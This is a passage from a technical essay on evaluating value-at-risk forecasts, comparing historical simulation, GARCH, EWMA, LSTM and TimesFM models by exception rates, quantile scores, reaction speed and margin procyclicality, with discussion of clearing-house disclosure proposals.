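| Rolling normal | 0 | 3.34% | 1 | 5.37 |
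| GARCH, normal noise | 2 | 2.57% | 0 | 4.84 |
| GARCH, Student-t noise | 3 | 1.95% | 3 | 4.48 |
| LSTM | 14 | 1.24% | 19 | 4.07 |

Historical simulation and the LSTM tie on exception rate, at 14 portfolios each, but the LSTM has the best average quantile score, about 9% below those of its nearest rivals.

In Ormaniec and colleagues' results, historical simulation's exception rate was strictly closer to 1% than the network's on ten portfolios. The network had too many exceptions on seven of those, although they write that it was typically too conservative where historical simulation had the better rate.

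Historical simulation and GARCH with Student-t noise have practically the same average score. In the plots, historical simulation clearly lags when volatility rises towards the end of the period, and it takes longer to come down afterwards. GARCH reacted faster but did not score better, probably because its forecasts were too low on average. Its exception rate was nearly twice the target. When volatility moves only moderately, an error in the level of the forecasts can worsen the score as much as a late reaction.

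### The test period that began in March 2020

| Method, 2020–2022 | Portfolios with rate closest to 1% | Average rate | Portfolios with best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 16 | 1.30% | 0 | 11.24 |
| Rolling normal | 0 | 2.12% | 0 | 11.57 |
| GARCH, normal noise | 4 | 1.55% | 3 | 6.31 |
| GARCH, Student-t noise | 9 | 1.25% | 10 | 6.19 |
| LSTM | 7 | 1.48% | 12 | 6.70 |

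Historical simulation now has the exception rate closest to 1% on 16 portfolios but the best quantile score on none. Its average quantile score is 82% higher than that of GARCH with Student-t noise, and on seven portfolios it is more than twice as high.

The 16 wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because six are ties and another six would have been ties if the number of exceptions had differed by one. The average exception rate across all portfolios is slightly closer to 1% for GARCH with Student-t noise than for historical simulation.

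Two very different methods had the same exception rate on the combination of the fourth of five book-to-market groups and the second of five profitability groups.

| | Historical simulation | Rolling normal | GARCH, normal | GARCH, Student-t | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, 2017–2019 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Score, 2017–2019 | 3.56 | 4.42 | 4.02 | 3.66 | 3.33 |
| Rate, 2020–2022 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
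| Score, 2020–2022 | 11.01 | 11.36 | 5.20 | 5.10 | 4.73 |

In the second period, historical simulation and GARCH with normal noise each had exactly five exceptions in 500 days, so both would do perfectly on Kupiec's test. But historical simulation's quantile score was more than twice as high, and the difference added up to 29 percentage points of portfolio value over the period.

That sum can only come from larger uncovered losses or from higher forecasts. If the two methods had the same average forecast, the loss on each of historical simulation's five exceptions must have exceeded the forecast by about 6 points more than on GARCH's. If higher forecasts explained the whole sum, historical simulation's VaR would have had to be 5.8 points above GARCH's every day for two years. Crash losses stayed in historical simulation's window for a year, and the higher forecasts that resulted may explain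 some of the gap, but most of it has to be uncovered losses from March 2020.

### Slowness and overshoot in the scores

Ormaniec and colleagues conclude that the mean quantile score can identify how a method responds to changing volatility, while the exception rate cannot. They are right about the slow response of historical simulation in 2020, and the example above is very clear evidence of it. The score was much less informative about that slowness in the calm period, when historical simulation and GARCH scored about the same.

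The claim is also doubtful for overshoot. In the plots, the LSTM's forecast rises far above GARCH's in March 2020. Ormaniec and colleagues call this a disadvantage in practice because it would tie up a lot of capital, and explain that the LSTM had not trained on such extreme scenarios. Its training data ran to about the beginning of 2016, so they included the 2008 crisis. Yet the LSTM had the lowest score on 12 portfolios, more than any other method.

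The quantile score penalizes overshoot only lightly. A forecast that stands 10 percentage points above the true VaR for 20 days adds 2 points to the total over the test period, or 0.4 to the average score on the scale of the tables. The typical gap between the LSTM and GARCH with Student-t noise on a portfolio is also about 0.4, in either direction. An overshoot of that size could therefore change which model ranks higher in a close comparison, but a reader could not tell from the scores alone that it had happened. A network that went much too high in March could offset the penalty on other days, or even during the crash itself, by covering losses that GARCH did not.

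The network's overshooting doesn't show up in the exception rates either. A method that only overshot would have too few exceptions, but the network's exception rate averaged 1.48% because its forecasts were too low at other times.

The network did very badly on only one portfolio, the one with the highest book-to-market ratio and the highest profitability. Its score there was 17.54, against 9.18 for GARCH with Student-t noise, and its exception rate was 3.4%, or 17 exceptions instead of five. Both statistics show the failure, which came from forecasts that were too low, not from overshoot.

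### Counting wins

According to the abstract, the LSTM outperforms all the other estimators on both statistics on real market data. In the calm period, it ties for first on the exception rate and ranks first on the score. But in the period with the crash, it ranks third on the exception rate, behind historical simulation and GARCH with Student-t noise.

The LSTM ranks first on the quantile score only when methods are ranked by wins, meaning the number of portfolios on which each has the lowest score. Both GARCH models have better average scores, though two portfolios account for most of the gap. Without those two, the averages are 6.15 for the LSTM and 6.10 for GARCH with Student-t noise. Compared directly, that GARCH model has the lower score on 13 portfolios and the LSTM on 12. The LSTM has the most wins overall partly because the two GARCH models split theirs.

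The results for the 25 portfolios are not independent, because the portfolios hold stocks from the same market over the same days, and they all fell together in March 2020. A method that happened to have a high forecast on the worst two or three days would do well on most of them at once. Ormaniec and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences in scores, so we can't tell how many of the wins are luck. The gap between historical simulation and the other methods in 2020 is too large and too uniform for luck to be a concern, but 12 wins against 10 is not evidence that one method is better.

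*Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (2026), a newer study of 28 VaR models on eight stock indices, counts differently. For each index, it builds a model confidence set by repeatedly removing the model with the worst quantile score relative to the others, until a test can no longer distinguish those that remain. Each model's tally is the number of indices on which it remains in the set. Several models can therefore get credit on the same index when the data can't separate them, as would almost certainly have happened with the LSTM and GARCH on many of the 25 portfolios.

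### Foundation models

Since 2022 the networks have grown. A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many unrelated series that can forecast a new one with little or no further training. In *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) tested Google's TimesFM, which has 200 million parameters and was trained on about 100 billion data points, none of them financial. They adjusted it to stock returns from 2005 to 2014, then forecast VaR for the S&P 100 index and 91 of its stocks until September 2023, making 2,268 forecasts for each.

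The comparison included a generalised autoregressive score (GAS) model, which raises its VaR forecast only after an exception, by an amount that grows with the loss, and lowers it gradually on other days. The GARCH and GAS models kept the parameters estimated from the first ten years of data, while historical simulation used a moving window of 512 days.

The table shows the number of assets, out of 92, on which each 1% VaR forecast passed three backtests at the 1% significance level. A correct forecast should pass each test on about 91 assets.

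| Forecast | Kupiec | Christoffersen, joint | Dynamic quantile | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, one day ahead | 77 | 79 | 53 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| TimesFM, 21 days ahead | 83 | 53 | 35 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| TimesFM, 63 days ahead | 80 | 43 | 18 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| GAS | 69 | 72 | 55 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| GARCH, skewed Student-t noise | 73 | 72 | 46 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| Historical simulation | 83 | 43 | 8 | 0.068 | 0.067 |

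Historical simulation is joint first on Kupiec's test and far behind on the dynamic quantile test.

The three versions of TimesFM are the same network and differ mainly in how quickly they can react. The 63-day version forecasts each of the next 63 trading days from the same input, so the latest data behind a forecast can be up to three months old. Its average exception rate error at the 1% level was the closest to zero of any method in the study. Compared with the one-day version, its exception rate was slightly better, but its mean score was 11% worse and it passed the dynamic quantile test on a third as many assets.

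Goel and colleagues emphasise that TimesFM beat the econometric models on the exception rate. On the quantile score, its one-day version was level with GAS. That version's score was on average 9.5% lower than that of historical simulation. A Diebold–Mariano test found this gap significant at the 5% level on more than half of the assets, but at the 1% level on at most half, even with nearly nine years of forecasts.

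GARCH is no better than historical simulation by mean score, but it is clearly better by median score. The GARCH forecasts did very badly on some stocks, with a worst score of 0.144 against 0.115 for historical simulation, and those stocks pull up the mean. The ranking of the two methods by score therefore depends on how one combines the scores across assets.

Adjusting TimesFM to stock returns raised the number of assets on which its one-day forecasts passed Kupiec's test from 40 to all 92, but improved the mean score only from 0.300 to 0.297. Goel and colleagues could compare the two versions only from the 10% level upwards, because the unadjusted model does not supply lower quantiles.

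Ormaniec and colleagues give a small example of the same thing. They used the rolling normal estimator to make 5% forecasts for the NASDAQ-100 index from 2005 to 2021, with and without its correction for having to estimate the standard deviation. The correction reduced the number of exceptions from 255 to 241 but left the score at 0.155.

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that foundation models like TimesFM varied widely in accuracy. For volatility one day ahead, two of them, including the newer TimesFM 2.5, were more accurate than a HAR model in logarithms on most dates, while most of the others were less accurate. The study does not forecast VaR, and a better volatility forecast need not lead to a much better VaR score.

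Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, found that neural networks and decision trees predicted the volatility of Dow Jones stocks better than several HAR models, often by a statistically significant margin. When they turned the forecasts into VaR, the machine-learning methods passed the tests of unconditional and conditional coverage and still scored better than the HAR models, but by smaller and less significant margins. One likely reason is that small errors in a VaR forecast barely affect its score.

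### Where the two statistics agree

Sometimes neither statistic separates the models. *A Semiparametric Real-Time GARCH Model with Nonstationary Variance* (2026) compares three GARCH variants. At the 1% level, two of them have the same p-value of 0.909 on Christoffersen's joint test, and their quantile scores are 0.0224 and 0.0225. The third also passes the test, but it ranks last on both measures, with a p-value of 0.225 and a score of 0.0230.

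Exception rates and scores sometimes favour the same model. In *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026), an LSTM-based generator of market scenarios had the best overall score and the exception rate closest to the target. Losses exceeded its 5% VaR 6.6% of the time, against 14.8% for DCC-GARCH, a GARCH model that lets correlations between assets change over time. In *A Markov duration model with power-law decay via level—slope matching*, Lee (2026) studied the waiting time between price changes rather than VaR, and found that quantile scores and exceedance rates favoured different models.

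*When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* provides the most useful recent evidence on when to expect agreement. It compares twelve methods on a portfolio of stocks and bonds over 3,772 days from 2011 to 2025, at the 2.5% level. Its score evaluates VaR and expected shortfall together, so the values can't be compared with quantile scores, but lower is still better. Several of the methods estimate each asset's volatility with GARCH and differ only in how they estimate the correlations between assets. The table shows seven of the twelve methods.

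| Method | Exception rate (target 2.5%) | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 2.49% | −3.972 |
| Mixture of correlations, fixed weight | 2.62% | −4.204 |
| Exponentially weighted correlations | 2.68% | −4.203 |
| Mixture, weights from machine learning | 2.78% | −4.199 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 2.84% | −4.197 |
| GARCH, Student-t noise | 2.86% | −4.183 |
| EWMA, normal noise | 3.29% | −4.109 |

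Historical simulation had 94 exceptions against a target of 94.3, but it had the worst score of all twelve methods. The dynamic quantile test rejected it with a p-value below 0.001.

Without the one method that doesn't react to volatility, the other eleven in the table rank in exactly the same order by exception rate as by quantile score. With all twelve included, the two rankings differ by only one small swap. The eleven methods all follow volatility in some way, and all have too many exceptions. Much of the difference between them seems to be how far too low their forecasts are, and the two statistics agree on that. They disagree when one method reacts to volatility and another doesn't.

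The study set out to test whether machine learning improves on giving the two correlation estimates equal weight. Over 15 years, the two mixtures differ by two exceptions. The scores differ by 0.0017 in favour of machine learning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0035 in its favour to 0.0002 against it. The p-value is 0.576 after correction for the number of comparisons.

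## Measuring reaction speed and overshoot directly

The LSTM network's overshoot in March 2020 was visible only in a plot. Measures of the forecast's path over time quantify this kind of behavior.

### Five measures of the path

Suppose volatility jumps and then stays at its new level. Let $V_k$ be the forecast after $k$ returns at the new level, and let $V^*$ be the true value-at-risk (VaR) at that level.

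| Measure | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Days to rise | smallest $k$ with $V_k \ge 0.9\,V^*$ | True VaR |
| Days to come back, after a fall in volatility | smallest $k$ with $V_k \le 1.1\,V^*$ | True VaR |
| Peak over settled level | $\max_k V_k \,/\, V_{\text{settled}}$ | The forecasts, and a market that has settled |
| Largest rise over $n$ days | $\max_t\,(V_t - V_{t-n})/V_{t-n}$ | The forecasts |
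| Peak-to-trough ratio | $\max_t V_t \,/\, \min_t V_t$ | The forecasts |

The first two measures are meant for simulations, where the true VaR is known. With real data, a multiple of realised volatility can stand in for the true VaR. An analyst looking back may also use returns from after the jump, which forecasters did not have at the time. Twenty daily returns estimate a standard deviation only to within about 16%, which is too imprecise for a 90% threshold, so intraday returns are much better.

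The last two measures can be computed without knowing the true VaR, but they are hard to interpret without it. When the standard deviation goes from 1 to 3, a perfect forecast rises by 200% overnight and has a peak-to-trough ratio of 3. A large value may therefore indicate either overshoot or a prompt reaction.

### A step up and a step down

Let the standard deviation rise from 1 to 3 after a long calm spell, stay there for a year, and fall back. After $k$ turbulent days the EWMA's variance averages $9-8\lambda^k$. The forecast reaches 90% of the new 1% VaR when that variance is $0.81\times 9=7.29$, so

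$$k=\frac{\ln(1.71/8)}{\ln\lambda},$$

which gives 25 days for $\lambda=0.94$ and 51 for $\lambda=0.97$. On the way down, the variance has to fall to 1.21. That takes 59 and 120 days, because the EWMA must now close 97% of the variance gap instead of 79%.

A 250-day historical simulation reaches 90% of the new VaR after about 138 turbulent days, when they fill 55% of its window. Once the turbulence ends, the estimate takes 244 days to fall back to within 10% of the calm level, by which time only about six turbulent days are left in the window. The delay is the same whether the turbulence lasted 25 days or 250.

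| Forecast | Days to rise | Days to come back |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, 250 days | 138 | 244 |
| Rolling normal, 250 days | 197 | 244 |
| EWMA, $\lambda=0.97$ | 51 | 120 |
| EWMA, $\lambda=0.94$ | 25 | 59 |
| GARCH, $a=0.17$, $b=0.8$ | 12 | 16 |

The 90% threshold matters because this GARCH forecast settles at 93% of the true VaR, so its average path would never reach a 95% threshold.

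These figures describe average paths, and individual paths differ a lot. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2024), in *The Impulsive Approach to Procyclicality*, simulated the same step up many times, with 500 days on either side of it. For $\lambda=0.97$ the delay averaged 50 days, but 5% of paths took 22 days or fewer and 5% took 93 or more. For historical simulation the average was 169 days, a month longer than the average path suggests. That forecast has to wait for three losses of at least 6.28, which takes 165 days on average and more than a year on a few paths.

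### One isolated shock

Suppose a calm market has a single return of 10 standard deviations, up or down, and then carries on as before. The EWMA variance with $\lambda=0.94$ becomes $0.94+0.06\times100=6.94$. The VaR forecast jumps 2.6-fold, from 2.33 to 6.13, while the true VaR stays at 2.33. The forecast then takes about 54 calm days to get back within 10% of the true VaR.

The expected regret over all those days totals about 0.6. A single exception that exceeds the forecast by 0.6 percentage points adds about the same amount to the quantile score.

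The GARCH forecast overshoots much more, jumping to 9.8, but it comes back in 20 days and has a total regret of only 0.44. The score depends on the area under the overshoot, so a high, brief peak can be penalized less than a lower, longer one.

Whether 6.13 is an overshoot depends on what happens next. If the shock had been the start of a turbulent spell with a standard deviation of 3, the forecast would have been 12% too low. A forecaster who stayed at 2.33 would then have had a regret of 0.32 a day, so two days of ignoring real turbulence would have added about as much regret as the EWMA's whole false alarm. The comparison is different for someone who has to post $V$ in cash, because the false alarm means finding another 3.8% of the portfolio's value by the next morning.

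### Exception rates by volatility state

The two standard statistics can also tell more about timing if one stops averaging them over all days.

The exception rate can be computed separately for calm and turbulent days. Counting exceptions on turbulent days alone was enough to tell the constant forecaster from the ideal one in most years. With real data, days could be sorted by the previous evening's 20-day volatility or by an index of option prices such as the VIX. The ratio of short-run to long-run volatility is also useful because it separates days when volatility is rising from days when it is falling, and a slow forecast errs in opposite directions on the two.

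The analyst has to define the states before looking at the exceptions. Over 500 days, divided into twenty 25-day months, a correct 1% forecast has a 41% chance of two or more exceptions in at least one month. An analyst who then labels that month "the turbulent period" will find an exception rate of at least 8% there. Sorting days by their own returns is worse, because every exception is by definition a day with a large loss.

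Zhong and Wu (2026), in *Marking-Aware Sequential VaR Recalibration for Standardized Option Books*, avoid choosing states by reporting the highest exception rate in any 50 consecutive trading days, alongside the overall rate and the quantile score. They forecast the 10% VaR of option portfolios on two US stock indices with a machine-learning model and corrected the forecast each day using its recent errors. The correction brought the overall rates close to target and gave the lowest worst-window rate among the methods compared, though some clustering remained. The worst-window rate needs its own benchmark because, over 1,000 days, even a correct 10% forecast has a better than 90% chance of a 50-day window with at least eight exceptions, a rate of 16%.

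Splitting by state does less for overshoot, because even a correct 1% forecast often has no exceptions on two years' worth of turbulent days.

### Score differences day by day

For the quantile score, the remedy is to add up the difference between two forecasts $A$ and $B$ as time passes and plot the running total:

$$D_t=\sum_{s\le t}\bigl[S(V^A_s,L_s)-S(V^B_s,L_s)\bigr].$$

On a day when neither forecast has an exception, the difference in quantile scores is exactly $\alpha(V^A_s-V^B_s)$. In a plot of the cumulative difference, overshoot by $A$ therefore appears as a gentle upward slope, and an uncovered loss appears as a jump. The plot shows whether a lead came from hundreds of ordinary days or from a single day.

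The halving forecaster states half the true VaR on turbulent days. In a typical year, the constant forecaster falls behind the halving one by 2.7 over 225 calm days and recovers 0.9 over 25 turbulent ones. The annual average shows only that the halving forecaster is ahead, but the plot also shows that its lead shrinks on turbulent days.

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White turned this idea into a test in 2006. The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether the average score difference $d_t$ is zero. Giacomini and White ask whether anything known the day before predicts it. One chooses a vector $h_{t-1}$ of such quantities, for instance a constant and an indicator of turbulence, and computes

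$$T\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z,\qquad Z_t=h_{t-1}\,d_t,$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of $Z_t$ and $\hat\Omega$ estimates its variance. If neither forecast is predictably better, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per element of $h$. A rejection also suggests what to do, since a regression of $d_t$ on $h_{t-1}$ estimates which forecast will have the lower score tomorrow. In the example, that is the halving forecast in calm markets and the constant one in turbulence. The turbulent-day advantage reaches two standard errors after about 37 turbulent days, or a year and a half in this market.

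The null hypothesis concerns whole forecasting methods, including the length of the estimation window, so a method can lose because its parameter estimates are noisy even if its model is right. This suits VaR, where the window is often the main difference between two banks' methods.

### When a rising VaR drains cash

Path measures matter most where VaR sets margin, the collateral that traders post against possible losses. In a 2015 study for the Bank of England, Gurrola-Perez and Murphy explain how margin differs from bank capital. Capital backs a bank's whole trading book, and short-term jumps in the requirement hardly affect its cash. Traders have to fund margin, often by the next morning, and their positions may be small and one-sided.

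A margin model is procyclical if it requires more margin for the same portfolio when markets are stressed. *An investigation into the procyclicality of risk-based initial margin models* (Murphy, Vasios and Vause, 2014) introduced the peak-to-trough ratio and the largest $n$-day rise to measure procyclicality. The concern became urgent in March 2020, when the initial margin held by clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, rose by roughly $300 billion, or about 40%.

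The 2015 study applied both measures to filtered historical simulation, using a position in US crude oil futures. Plain historical simulation had a peak-to-trough ratio of 1.69. With filtering, the ratio was 2.02 when the current volatility came from an EWMA with $\lambda=0.99$, 2.53 with 0.97 and 2.97 with 0.95. The largest five-day rise was 0.39% of the position's value without filtering, and 1.00%, 2.27% and 3.18% with filtering at the same three values of $\lambda$.

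Exception counts would hardly have revealed these differences. On another portfolio in the study, long gas and gasoil futures and short crude oil, plain historical simulation had 9 exceptions in 1,000 days and two filtered versions had 9 and 12. None of these methods failed its backtests on that portfolio, but one of the filtered versions failed all three tests on a position in the price difference between two kinds of crude oil.

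The study also includes a deliberately cynical model. It starts from 500-day historical simulation, then moves to a larger past loss whenever the last two years contain three or more exceptions and to a smaller one when they contain at most one. A correct model would average five exceptions over two years. This "ratchet" does not model volatility, yet it had 5 exceptions where plain historical simulation had 7, and it rose sooner than any other model in one volatile spell, so speed in a single episode is weak evidence that a model captures how the market behaves.

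### Overshoot in filtered historical simulation

Simulated volatility steps are more informative because they show how much of a rise in margin was warranted. The next table gives average results from the 2024 experiment by Gurrola-Perez and Murphy. The relative peak-to-trough ratio is the peak-to-trough ratio divided by its true value of 3, so 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the largest rises as multiples of the margin before the jump.

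| Method | Delay (days) | Relative peak-to-trough | Largest 5-day rise | Largest 30-day rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Historical simulation | 169 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Rolling normal | 198 | 1.10 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| EWMA, $\lambda=0.99$ | 152 | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| EWMA, $\lambda=0.97$ | 50 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Filtered, $\lambda=0.99$ | 47 | 1.75 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
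| Filtered, $\lambda=0.97$ | 29 | 1.84 | 1.08 | 2.07 |

Filtered historical simulation reacts fastest and overshoots most. Just after the jump, returns have a standard deviation of 3, but the volatility estimate is still close to 1. Dividing the returns by this estimate produces very large rescaled returns, which stay in the window for 250 days and keep the forecast too high for most of that time. A more gradual rise in volatility would cause less overshoot.

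The peak-to-trough ratio, however, reflects noise as well as overshoot. The EWMA's average path never goes above the true VaR, yet its relative ratio is 1.43 with $\lambda=0.97$ because random fluctuations over 1,000 days raise the peak and lower the trough. Noise also explains why the filtered model has a higher ratio with $\lambda=0.97$ than with $\lambda=0.99$, although its average path overshoots more with $\lambda=0.99$.

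Gurrola-Perez and Murphy repeated the experiment with heavy-tailed returns after the jump, scaled so that the true VaR was the same as in the earlier experiment. The largest five-day rise of the filtered model with $\lambda=0.97$ then averaged 3.7 times the original margin, and on the worst 5% of paths it was at least 9 times. A perfect forecast would still have risen by 2 times the original margin.

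### Tools that dampen the rise

European rules require clearing houses to use one of three tools against sudden rises in margin, while US rules let them choose the method. One tool is a 25% buffer on top of margin, to release when markets become volatile. In the simulations, the buffer barely helped, even though the risk manager released it the day after the jump. Margin fell back to its old, inadequate level, and later margin calls were as large as before.

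Another tool bases a quarter of the margin on a past period of stress. It cut the largest rises in margin by 25% and shortened the delay of the EWMA with $\lambda=0.97$ from 50 days to 43, but in a simulation where the risk manager had chosen a stress period with exactly the right volatility. In calm markets the margin is $0.75\times2.33+0.25\times6.98=3.49$, or 50% above the true VaR. Exceptions almost disappear, and the expected quantile score is 31% worse than the ideal forecaster's. The calm-day forecast is therefore worse by both standard statistics, which the tool's users accept in return for smaller margin calls later. The third tool, a floor based on ten years of volatility, has no effect once margin is above the floor.

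Murphy and Vause (2021), in *A CBA of APC*, suggest that whoever sets the margin should first choose a tolerable level of procyclicality, then adjust the model's parameters or the anti-procyclicality tools to reach it.

### A public measure of responsiveness

In January 2025 the Basel Committee (BCBS), the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) made ten proposals on margin in *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets*. The report asks clearing houses to publish a standard measure of how strongly margin responds to volatility, to weigh responsiveness internally against coverage and cost, and to offer simulators that show traders what their margin would be in a past crisis.

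The formula appears in a draft update, published for consultation in May 2026, of CPMI-IOSCO's *Public quantitative disclosure standards for central counterparties* (2015). For a product with margin $m_t$, the measure is

$$\max_{1\le d\le n,\;0\le w\le W}\ \frac{m_{t-w}-m_{t-w-d}}{m_{t-w-d}},$$

the largest percentage rise within $n$ business days over the past $W$ days. Clearing houses would report it every quarter for $n=1$ and $n=20$, looking back both three months and a year. Beside it they would report the same calculation for realised volatility, the standard deviation of daily returns over the previous three months, within ten business days of the margin's peak rise.

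Applied to the two examples above, with 60 days of returns for realised volatility, the measure gives these rises:

| | One isolated 10-standard-deviation loss, 1 day | Step from 1 to 3, 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| True VaR | 0% | 200% |
| Realised volatility | 63% | 91% |
| Historical simulation | 9% | 50% |
| EWMA, $\lambda=0.97$ | 99% | 116% |
| EWMA, $\lambda=0.94$ | 163% | 158% |

After the isolated loss, both EWMA forecasts rise by more than realised volatility, and they do overshoot. After the step, they again rise by more than realised volatility but are still too low. Realised volatility measured over three months of returns adjusts so slowly that a forecast that kept up with the market would look excessive. The comparison shows how two clearing houses responded to the same event, but it is much less useful for judging whether either response was right.

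BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin* (2025), a note on the consultation, reports a related objection from some clearing houses, that publishing the pair could mislead. Most other respondents wanted the measure. The three bodies kept it but limited it to single products, where margin and volatility are easier to compare than for whole portfolios. Respondents who ranked coverage, cost and responsiveness put coverage first.

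### Forecast stability

Outside finance, a growing literature treats forecast stability as a goal in itself. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), a study of battery trading, measures instability as the absolute change between successive quantile forecasts of the same hour's price. In that setting, changing a forecast means changing a trading plan. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviews earlier findings that instability and error are only weakly correlated, and that more stable forecasts give better results where changes are costly, even when they are no more accurate.

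In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), a training penalty on forecast changes steadied tail forecasts slightly more than central ones, but it also reduced tail accuracy slightly more.

Ideas about forecast stability from electricity forecasting need care when applied to VaR. An electricity forecaster revises a forecast for one fixed hour, so a change that later proves unnecessary is a nuisance. Each one-day VaR forecast is for a different day, and it should change when risk does. The word "stable" is also ambiguous. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (Sasaki and Omori, 2026) calls its VaR forecasts stable because their accuracy varies little across simulated samples. This does not show how much the forecasts move from day to day.

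### How much speed to buy

If one year in five is turbulent, then by a rough calculation, responding late to the rise and fall in volatility adds 2.2 to total regret for the EWMA forecast with $\lambda=0.94$ and 4.2 for the one with $\lambda=0.97$. The faster forecast is noisier, though. When volatility is constant, it varies around the true VaR with a standard deviation of about 12%, against 9% for the slower one. Over the five years, this noise adds 1.9 to the faster forecast's regret and 1.0 to the slower one's. Total regret is 4.1 for the faster forecast and 5.2 for the slower, so the faster one has the better quantile score.

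But noise alone makes the faster forecast's daily changes add up to about 118 percentage points over the five years, compared with 59 for the slower forecast. If the user loses more than about 0.018 for each point of change, which is the amount the score adds for holding one point of $V$ for two days, the slower forecast is the better choice.

A change in the forecast affects users differently. A US bank's capital requirement is based on a 60-day average, which smooths out both daily noise and quick reactions. A trader who must borrow to meet margin calls may prefer to post too much margin in calm times to avoid a large call in a crisis. The clearing house that collects the margin bears the uncovered loss if that trader defaults, so it has more reason to want a fast response. A forecast that lags by 50 trading days leaves it with too little margin for ten weeks, when defaults are most likely.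 Gurrola-Perez and Murphy conclude that no level of procyclicality is correct in itself, and that the choice of the core model matters far more than the dampening tools.
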